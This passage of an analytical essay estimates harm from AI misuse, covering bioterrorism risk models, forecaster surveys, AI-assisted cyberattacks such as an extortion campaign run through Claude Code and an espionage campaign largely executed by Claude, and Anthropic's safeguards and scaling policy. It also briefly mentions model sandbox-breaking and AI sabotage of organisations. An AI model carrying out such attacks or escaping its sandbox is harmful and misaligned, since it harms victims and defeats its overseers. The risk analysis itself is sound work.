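The reviewers' medians were similar to the report's for the overall level of risk, as Righetti concludes, but they imply much less added harm from AI, which is the only harm a safeguard can remove. Righetti's medians imply that AI adds 12,000 deaths a year, and the reviewers' imply 2,000. Subtracting one median from another is crude, since the two medians may reflect different reviewers' views. The reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably pulled their numbers towards the report's.

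The superforecasters differed from Righetti mainly on motive. Their median estimate of how many science and engineering graduates would attempt an attack was about three times as high. Both groups of reviewers gave people without such degrees a lower chance of carrying an attack through than Righetti did. But individual reviewers disagreed with each other much more than the groups did, and on some inputs one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's.

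### Why the average is far above the median

On Righetti's central estimate, there would be no such epidemic in about 99 years out of 100, even with AI. The figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the toll of a rare disaster averaged over all years, including those without one.

This estimate is also a median. Righetti ran the model many thousands of times, drawing each input from a range, and half the runs gave a higher expected toll. The expected-harm formula requires the mean of all the runs, which is larger because a few runs gave enormous tolls. If the results without AI roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Righetti's range implies a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year, four times the median. About half of that mean comes from the highest 5% of runs. By the same method, the mean with AI is roughly 60,000 to 80,000, so AI would add at least 50,000 expected deaths a year instead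 of 12,000.

The number of deaths per epidemic is skewed in the same way. Righetti compared several estimates based on past epidemics and on forecasts, most of which gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Much of that average comes from epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, which nobody alive has seen. Leaving them out cut the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

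An older calculation in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* is even more sensitive to the largest attacks. It uses studies of past chemical and biological terrorism, in which an attack that killed ten times as many people was about a third as likely. If that pattern holds, each tenfold increase in deaths contributes about three times as much to expected harm as the previous one. The total then depends almost entirely on the largest attack the analyst includes, and more data on small attacks cannot show how large that should be.

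### The assumptions that matter most

Ability and willingness have a multiplicative effect on expected deaths. Righetti started from an estimate of about 2,000 expected deaths a year. The total stayed below 10,000 when only the share of science and engineering graduates who could do the laboratory work was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when only the share who would try was raised to one in a million a year. With both changes, it passed 100,000.

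The main AI scenario includes a milder version of this effect. Righetti assumes that once AI makes success more likely, people outside the most expert group become twice as willing to try. That is plausible, since fewer people will spend a year on a project that is almost certain to fail. But it is a guess, and with Righetti's central inputs it accounts for a little under half of the increase in risk. Without it, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7% instead of a little over 1%.

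Willingness is also among the inputs with the weakest evidence. Righetti estimates that between 0.03 and 3 in every million people with a relevant doctorate would try each year, a hundredfold range. Interest in a method can change quickly after a prominent event. COVID-19, the one recent natural experiment, does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to the Islamic State or al-Qaeda. That is mildly reassuring, but lone attackers may react differently.

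The chance that an attack causes an epidemic was also contentious. In a larger survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the answers to one of the underlying questions fell into two clusters. Righetti gave those answers little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts instead. There may be good security reasons for keeping those conversations private, but readers have to take an important estimate on trust.

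In a more extreme scenario, where AI also helped attackers cause deadlier outbreaks, Righetti's median estimate would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 expected deaths a year, while the annual chance of an epidemic would rise only from about 1% to 1.3%. A trial that counts how many novices succeed would miss nearly all of the increase in expected deaths.

As with pathway B in the first section, the historical record cannot narrow these ranges much. Fifty years without such an epidemic would favour Righetti's lower estimate of the risk without AI over the upper one by only about two to one.

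### What a larger group of forecasters expected

Williams and colleagues' main question was broader than Righetti's. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that likelihood. Righetti used some of the results as inputs to the GovAI model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

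In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey, though most respondents had not expected this until after 2030.

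After o3 had matched the virologists, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters a very similar question about 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the earlier group had predicted for this case. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered a second time after learning the results of the Active Site trial. The two surveys had different respondents, but the contrast suggests that people overestimate how far a hypothetical test result would change their minds. Estimates in the later group initially varied widely, with a quarter of forecasters giving 0.005% or less and a quarter giving 1% or more.

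The later survey's "human-caused" category also includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, so its 0.3% is not an estimate for lone attackers, or even for terrorism. The survey also uses a threshold of 100,000 deaths, while Righetti uses 10,000, although the 0.3% looks compatible with Righetti's 0.15%.

The earlier survey is more useful on safeguards. When the experts imagined that AI had made half of all non-experts able to do the relevant laboratory work, their median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. Part of that reduction comes from screening by suppliers, so a single AI company can't claim all of it.

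*We don't know how concerned experts are*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the survey should change few minds because only 46 of about 1,500 invited experts completed it. That 3% response rate is a weakness. The organisers had warned people to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and experts who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to spend that much time on it. The survey could also underrepresent the most worried experts, if they were too busy or too wary of discussing the subject, and nobody has surveyed the people who declined.

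### Who is the likeliest attacker?

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson ask whether a biological attack, if one happened, would more likely come from one of many attackers with few resources or one of a few powerful ones. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of independent steps, and more powerful attackers are more likely to complete each one. They compare the danger from different attackers but don't estimate an annual probability, as Righetti does.

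Sandberg and Nelson find that when an attack requires many steps, the culprit is likely to be powerful, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 weak attackers each have a 50% chance of completing each step, and ten powerful ones each have a 95% chance. With twelve steps, about 2.4 weak attackers would succeed, compared with 5.4 powerful ones. With six steps, about 156 weak attackers would succeed, compared with 7 powerful ones. Halving the number of steps helps the powerful attackers much less because they were already likely to complete each one.

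In practice, the steps are unlikely to be equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson find that when difficulty varies, the hardest step limits attackers most, which is the bottleneck effect described in the first section.

Righetti's central inputs produce a similar shift among lone attackers. Without AI, people with a relevant doctorate account for about three-quarters of the risk. With AI, the risk from this group doubles, but its share falls to about a fifth, and science and engineering graduates account for most of the rest. This result depends on assuming that AI helps graduates a great deal, so it isn't evidence that AI will. It does show how most of the risk could plausibly come from experts today and from novices later.

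### A survey of 24 AI risks

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much broader in scope. In it, MIT researchers asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For each risk, the experts distributed probability across five levels of severity, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

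On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including the category for weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 stayed above 5%. "Catastrophe" here covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms.

Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, which makes the threshold of a million deaths equivalent to $8.75 trillion, nearly ninety times the financial threshold. A 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean a 10% chance of an expensive cyberattack and almost no chance of a million deaths. The weapons category also combines cyberattacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the survey cannot be used to rank them.

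The probabilities look high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely within five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but other forecasters expect much less. Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave at most a one-in-four chance that an AI-driven event would kill as few as 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031. MIT's inclusion of intangible harms explains some of the gap. The rest may come from who answered, or from averaging, since a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median.

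The institute's forecasters expected such events to come mostly from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a second tier. This ranking is unsurprising at a threshold of 50 deaths, but it doesn't show what they would have ranked first at a threshold of a million.

### Attackers who adapt

A dispute over an earlier model is relevant to all of these estimates. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Experts estimated the probability of each choice a terrorist might make, and analysts multiplied these probabilities along the branches of an "event tree", a diagram of possible sequences of events. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment at DHS's request and judged it unsuitable for deciding how to reduce risk.

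Five members of the committee set out their objections for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They explain that terrorists choose their methods to exploit weaknesses, whereas DHS had treated those choices like earthquakes or reactor failures. They argue that the same approach would have made the September 2001 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities to that target and that weapon, and multiplying them would have given a tiny result.

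This example is less persuasive than it looks, because the probabilities of many individually improbable plots can add up to a large total. The committee raises a better objection in its full report. According to the National Academies, the council's parent body, DHS's probabilities for terrorists' choices did not depend on what the attack would achieve. If experts think an attacker is equally likely to use either of two methods, completely blocking one seems to halve the risk. But an attacker who learns of the block will use the other method, and the risk may not fall at all.

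The committee proposed that analysts model what attackers want and how they would respond to each defence. DHS replied that it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates.

This criticism only partly applies to Righetti's model. The model covers one pathway, so it doesn't rank methods against each other, and it lets attackers respond to better odds in a simple way, by assuming that their willingness increases. But the increase is a fixed number that Righetti chose. Righetti recognises this limitation and suggests that later researchers formally link ability and willingness. The model also doesn't let attackers switch to a different AI system when one company adds safeguards, or from an epidemic to a bombing when that would serve them better.

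Sandberg and Nelson's attackers are even more passive, since they pass or fail a fixed series of steps and never look for a shorter one. Survey respondents may have accounted for adaptation, but nobody can tell how many did. The criticism is strongest when someone uses any of these estimates to value a particular safeguard, because the safeguard gives the attacker something new to respond to.

Accounting for adaptation could also lower the estimates. Parnell and colleagues assume that intelligent adversaries choose the method that best achieves their aims, which for most terrorists in the historical record has been a gun or a bomb. A model built on that assumption might therefore predict fewer attempts to start an epidemic than Righetti does, except among the few people who want mass death for its own sake.

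### Using the estimates to set priorities

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the DHS assessment didn't show how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats. Righetti's estimates are in deaths and dollars, which at least allows comparison. The 12,000 deaths that AI adds in the main scenario come to about $100 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues put the added harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks at about $68 billion. That difference doesn't justify ranking epidemics first, since Righetti's 95th percentile is about 250 times the 5th, and one estimate assumes a future capability while the other concerns a publicly available model. No one seems to have made a comparably detailed estimate for AI-assisted shootings and bombings.

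The estimates are more useful for deciding what to do if a developer's model has the abilities in Righetti's scenario. In that case, even the experts' lower figures would imply 2,000 added deaths a year. A safeguard that prevented 80% of them would save 1,600 lives, compared with 20 for the safeguard on hypothetical pathway A, the common simple attack in the first section. The epidemic safeguard would therefore save more lives on average even if the developer thought its model had only slightly more than a 1% chance of having those abilities. With Righetti's own medians, the break-even chance is about 0.2%. This is a strong argument for testing models for such abilities and preparing safeguards early, though it is weaker for a model that has been well tested and falls far short of them.

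Righetti also reaches a moderate conclusion about policy, favouring targeted safeguards that leave most scientific and medical uses of AI alone. The reasoning is that without AI, the risk is well below other public health priorities, and that even if it were tens of thousands of expected deaths a year, reducing it would have to compete with work on natural pandemics and global health.

A single expected toll also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. The National Academies' *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* recommends a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of loss. Righetti's central figures without AI would give roughly a 0.15% annual chance of at least 10,000 deaths and less than a 0.01% chance of more than 10 million, because about one in twenty of the simulated epidemics kills that many. People who care most about preventing an extreme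 disaster could look at the high-loss end of the curve, while others could compare the expected totals.

Correcting the overall risk estimates from experience will be slow, but some of the inputs can be checked sooner. Researchers can run new laboratory trials to test whether AI makes more people capable of causing an epidemic, and AI companies can look for changes in how many users seem to be trying to cause one.

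## Cyberattacks, where both common and severe misuse can be observed

Deliberate epidemics are too rare for anyone to check Righetti's estimates against many real cases, but cyberattacks happen every day and cause measurable financial losses. Estimates of the yearly damage run to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Both people with few technical skills and government hackers have used AI in these attacks, so researchers can observe simple, common misuse and severe misuse in the same field, at least if they measure severity in dollars.

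Records of cyberattacks have large gaps. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and some keep quiet to protect their reputations, so published figures for the same statistic can differ widely.

### Three incidents

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The victims included government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions (The Japan Times, 2025).

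Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a spying operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the operation had about 30 targets worldwide, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of it by itself. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reported that the attackers breached only a few of the targets.

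A much larger loss followed in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

| | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal | Chinese state-sponsored group | North Korea, according to the FBI |
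| Organisations | At least 17 affected | About 30 targeted, a few breached | 1 |
| AI's part | Carried out attacks and made decisions; no percentage given | 80% to 90% of the operation | Attackers hijacked an AI tool |
| Known harm | Stolen records; ransom demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 | Breaches; no published loss | About $6.3 billion |

If each of the 17 organisations received one demand of $500,000, the criminal asked for $8.5 million in all. The Binance theft was about 740 times as large. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, it equals about 720 deaths, more than the 546 in START's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. (That comparison flatters the theft, since the thieves took the money and did not destroy it.)

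The 80% to 90% figure for the espionage campaign is the share of the work Claude did, not the uplift it provided. A state-sponsored group can usually find skilled people, so it might have breached the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly. The extortionist apparently worked alone, and Anthropic thinks AI can give one person the impact of a criminal team. AI may therefore have made more difference to the extortion, although there is no such percentage for that case.

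Anthropic also concludes that an attacker's skill no longer indicates how complex an attack will be. The extortion campaign supports this only modestly, because the criminal was probably not a beginner. Anthropic called the operation sophisticated, and the criminal had given Claude a set of preferred working methods.

AI's role in the Binance theft is in dispute. Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November 2026, found that the thieves had prepared for months and had hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element of the attack. He says the other steps needed no AI.

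Even if Segal is right about the other steps, AI could still have been decisive. The tool added little if the thieves had another way in, but nearly the whole $6.3 billion depended on it if they didn't. We can't tell which is true from the share of steps that involved AI. The case also exposes a gap in safeguards that check only for suspicious customers, because here the customer was the victim.

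### What an attack costs the attacker

Complex cyberattacks have mostly required well-funded groups because some stages take a long time and a lot of expertise. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is that AI could make those stages drastically cheaper, so that many more people could afford the whole attack.

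They compare their method to the way economists measure inflation, by pricing a basket of typical goods at different times. Their basket contains typical cyberattacks, and they aim to estimate how much cheaper a new AI model makes each one. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and one stage accounts for $80,000. Halving the cost of that stage cuts the total by 40%, whereas making a $5,000 stage free cuts it by only 5%. A model's average score across all stages would not show this difference.

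Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large collection of past incidents to choose seven types of attack. They selected them according to how common they were, how much damage they could do, and how likely AI was to help. The researchers then used reconstructions of real breaches and cost estimates from experts to identify where attackers had faced the greatest obstacles, and concentrated their tests there.

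This is a better starting point than testing whatever is easiest to test. But the data on AI misuse came at least partly from hacking groups that Google already knew, and a beginner with a new account is less likely to appear in such records. A fixed basket also understates a fall in prices because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheap, and attackers would presumably do the same. The framework allows for this by updating the basket, but it can do so only once someone has noticed or predicted the switch.

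The researchers' test results are now outdated. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of 50 challenges, and they judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. Their method is still useful for finding out what a new model changes, but a developer cannot tell from lower costs alone how many more people will attack or how much damage they will do.

### From costs to expected losses

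Researchers led by SaferAI, a non-profit, tried to estimate those quantities in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. For each, they used the expected-harm formula to estimate the yearly loss in dollars without useful AI, with the best models of late 2025, and with a future model able to complete every task in two sets of hacking challenges.

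With the models of late 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in the amateur scenario, but the researchers found no consistent relation between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them. No single term in the formula explained the increases. If the estimates are roughly right, a safeguard aimed only at beginners or only at states would therefore miss part of the added harm.

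That condition is very uncertain, because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the scenario that both assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in losses than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers had also picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so "seven of nine" isn't the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

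In one of the two exceptions, espionage by the most capable states, the estimated loss went down. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would hinder such attackers, though the researchers attribute part of the fall to their simulated experts giving overly narrow ranges. Anthropic had reported the Chinese campaign the month before, and it seems unlikely that a capable group would hand most of an operation to a tool that hindered it. One campaign can't refute the estimate, however, since a highly automated operation is not necessarily more successful and this group may not have been in the top tier.

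The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models are better suited to comparing scenarios and finding where experts disagree. DeepMind's framework is more practical for choosing tests, while SaferAI's is closer to what a developer needs to compare cyber risks with the risks of other kinds of misuse.

Both groups chose attacks partly by how often they had already happened, which suits common attacks better than unprecedented ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that its method has trouble with an attack nobody currently attempts. The starting number of attempts is zero, and it stays zero whatever the multiplier. The experts also gave estimates around an average, which poorly captures a rare attack that does enormous damage.

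### One model with two levels of access

SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities. Anthropic has tried to prevent this by releasing the same underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, explains that anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

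*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and Opus 5 does the same for biology. In principle, this withholds only the newer model's extra ability.

The company had introduced this arrangement in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage without safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient and had given only a handful of organisations access. Either the safeguards improved very quickly or the company became willing to accept more risk, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

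Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills that help a security team find and repair a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it. The company therefore blocks most cybersecurity work on its public models and relaxes the limits for users it has vetted. Under the rules in its *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants prove their identity, describe their work and meet security requirements that get stricter over three tiers. Individuals can get only the defensive tier, and the company reviews every organisation in the top tier together with the US government. It normally keeps data on how approved users use the models so it can look for misuse.

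These rules should work best against someone like the extortionist, who could open an ordinary account but would struggle to pass as a security firm. A state-sponsored group has more time and money to spend on getting access, and may have models of its own. Anthropic considers the risk that an approved organisation could pass on its access or be forced to do so. The Binance theft suggests a related risk, that an attacker could take control of a powerful AI tool inside a trusted organisation and use it.

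Many of the same abilities serve both common and severe cyberattacks, so one set of blocks can hinder both amateurs and skilled criminals. Anthropic's two-model release therefore does not require it to choose between the two kinds of attack, whereas a developer would have to choose between pathways A and B. The main trade-off is with defenders, whose work the blocks can also hinder. Pogorelec reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two fields account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's were in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but these figures cannot confirm that because they measure the burden on users, not the number of attacks prevented.

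The benefits to defenders are easier to see. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that organisations using an earlier Mythos model had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. In a test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it before an attacker exploits it, and nobody knows how many of the 10,000 flaws attackers would have used.

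### Can small incidents warn of a large one?

Anthropic described ten cases of misuse in its August 2025 report. A malware catalogue lists 37 labels for suspected actors under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one case may involve several actors and some of the 37 may have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Anthropic may also have become better at finding misuse. But because cases keep appearing, investigators can learn about new methods within months.

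After the extortion campaign, for example, Anthropic began building a detector for that kind of activity and shared technical information with partners. The campaign also showed that an AI agent could attack real networks, which was a useful warning before the company disclosed the much more automated espionage campaign, even though the attackers and their aims were different.

Frequent incidents could also help forecasters estimate how often a very large loss will occur. Suppose that 1,000 incidents a year cost at least $1 million each, and that incidents become a tenth as common with each tenfold increase in losses. A loss of at least $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe in MIT's survey, would then occur about once a century. With a single year's records, forecasters could narrow that interval to between 50 and 200 years, which is far more precise than any estimate they could make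 for pathway B with fifty years of records.

The calculation works only if the largest attacks follow the same pattern as the small ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. The Binance theft differed from the extortion campaign in more than size, because it took months of preparation and, if the FBI is right, the resources of a state. It also came to only about a sixteenth of $100 billion, so using the records to forecast a loss that large would mean extrapolating far beyond any of these three incidents. An attack meant to kill people by disabling essential services would differ even more, because the attacker might have no interest in money.

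Small incidents are therefore good warnings of larger attacks that use the same abilities against similar victims, but much weaker evidence about attacks with a different purpose. Failed attempts at more ambitious attacks might be more informative than another hundred successful extortions, but victims and attackers have little reason to publicise them. AI companies are better placed to notice these attempts if the attackers use their models.

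## How Anthropic's policy combines severity and likelihood

Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work on its public models, but its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy is a voluntary framework for what the company calls catastrophic risks. Two of its four capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. Of the other two, one covers AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the other covers AI systems that automate research.

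Anthropic's policy covers kinds of harm based on their severity. Anthropic then uses likelihood to help decide which routes to those harms to block. This resembles the severity-first rule that Gasiola and colleagues describe. A simple attack such as the hypothetical pathway A stays outside the policy no matter how often people attempt it.

### Which harms the policy covers

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. The ninth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when the company published a Risk Report that August. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most serious harms that advanced AI could cause, such as threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its plain sense, without a legal definition, so there is no minimum number of deaths or amount of dollar losses.

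Yet Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53, which does set specific thresholds. There are reasons for a law to be more specific than a voluntary policy, since a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it, while a voluntary policy can adapt to a threat nobody foresaw. But outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether an attack that killed 5,000 people, for example, would count.

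Lesser harms fall under Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its models. The company wants to keep the scaling policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Conventional attacks like those in GAO's test would normally fall under the Usage Policy. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted misuse in seven areas, including scams, surveillance and the development of conventional weapons. But only the catastrophic risks have capability thresholds and a published risk assessment every three to six months.

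Cyberattacks are a harder case. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the Usage Policy lists them with CBRN weapons among its "catastrophic harm categories", but they have no threshold in the scaling policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. None of the cyberattacks in the previous section came close to destabilising global systems. The February report also gives two reasons for putting biological and chemical weapons first that do not depend on the size of the harm: robust defences against them are harder to build than cyberdefences, and an attack may come without early warning. Both reasons seem right, and the second fits the record, since cyber incidents are frequent but there are very few recorded attempts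 to cause epidemics.

### From severe harms to likely routes

Anthropic also ranks weapons by how much difference AI could make. Its earlier policies covered all four CBRN categories, but the February report concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because access to materials is a bigger obstacle for nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. It gives top priority to biological weapons that could start a pandemic, reasoning that their consequences make the expected harm substantial even if few people attempt an attack. It thinks chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, which would give the authorities chances to intervene.

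Likelihood matters more once Anthropic has chosen which weapons to guard against. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include software that screens conversations and blocks dangerous answers, vetting of users who need exemptions, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's 2025 report on these safeguards describes them as addressing "the most salient and high-likelihood paths" to CBRN weapons. The February report follows the same approach, listing eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a protected model and giving most attention to the one Anthropic considers most likely.

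The company used a similar argument about model theft. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned in the policy's change log that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting unprotected access, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

This is a reasonable way to use limited resources, but it has two weaknesses. First, counting potential attackers makes much less sense when a single success could be catastrophic than when each attacker adds a little harm. The man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters was an insider, though at a government laboratory. Second, blocking the most likely route makes the others more attractive, so a ranking of routes by likelihood starts to go out of date as soon as the company acts on it. Anthropic says it watches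 for changes in its assessment of the threat, and its screening is meant to block dangerous answers whichever route the attacker takes.

### The two weapons thresholds

The thresholds differ in both the attacker's sophistication and the severity of the attack.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
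| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
| What the AI must be able to do | Help significantly | Replace a kind of expert of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world |
| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Extend protections at least as strong to the likeliest routes, and advise governments on detection and response |

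The known-weapons threshold combines fairly low attacker sophistication with very high severity. The attacker is better trained than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case and closer to the science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model. The novel-weapons threshold involves both greater sophistication and greater severity. Anthropic also considers likelihood in its safeguards for that threshold, which it plans to design to cover "the most likely vectors for this threat".

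A skilled, wealthy group that wants to use a known weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo did, fits neither description well. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects AI to make little difference to such groups because they could already do the work. He objects that making the work much easier still matters. Aum's record supports him, since all its biological attacks failed and better advice could have helped it a lot. This gap matters less in practice, because software that blocks a dangerous answer blocks it for students and scientists alike.

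Version 3.3, from 26 May 2026, revised the novel-weapons threshold. In February, Anthropic had described this threat as "moderately resourced" attackers making novel weapons with potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The revision lowered the required severity to harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. It also narrowed the test of the AI, which must now be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic said it made these changes "to better track the threat model of concern". The five changes it lists for version 3.4 do not alter either weapons threshold.

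The lower severity makes the threshold easier to cross, but the narrower test makes it harder. A model could greatly help a capable team in many small ways and still stay below the threshold because it didn't replace the specialist. Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

### How likely Anthropic thinks an attack is

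The August 2026 Risk Report came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a Benzinga article on Webull. In February it had rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

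Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic now thinks "low" would have been the right rating in February too, so the apparent increase may not reflect a change in risk. The August report also disclosed that the biological screening had not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, about 133 million exchanges in all. Like Anthropic, Mowshowitz is most worried that there may be other mistakes of the same kind. A safeguard only works if it is running, and developers can't find out whether it is by estimating attackers' skill or motives.

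For novel weapons the report does give probabilities. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic breaks the catastrophe into three steps:

- The chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 is 1% to 10%.
- If it does, the chance that someone releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade.

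He gives the overall range as 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the steps gives 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for one threat actor, so the two ranges match exactly if Anthropic assumed ten actors.

The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, which is enough to change which pathway takes priority. Suppose the range is the risk without AI, and the catastrophe kills 10 million people, roughly the toll of COVID-19. (Anthropic expects that the damage could be at least ten times worse.) The expected toll would be between 50 and 20,000 deaths a year. If AI doubled the risk, it would add at least 50 deaths a year, twice what it adds on pathway A. If AI raised the risk by a tenth, it would add between 5 and 2,000 deaths a year, which could be more or less than it adds on pathway A.

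Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low. Anthropic cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% to 10% chance that a threat actor will try. The steps also depend on each other, since a programme that expects to succeed is more likely to make the attempt, and AI could raise the chances of both attempt and success. Parnell and colleagues criticised the 2006 DHS assessment on similar grounds. In both cases, combining modest-looking numbers could produce a reassuring result that nobody has checked as a whole.

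Anthropic publishes its risk ratings for known weapons in words rather than numbers, and Mowshowitz points out that it has no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". The ratings also do not seem to measure probability alone. In February, Anthropic called the sequence of events leading to a novel-weapons catastrophe "highly unlikely", yet it rated that risk higher than the risk from known weapons. Severity or uncertainty must have raised the rating, but readers cannot tell by how much.

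### Flexibility and judgement

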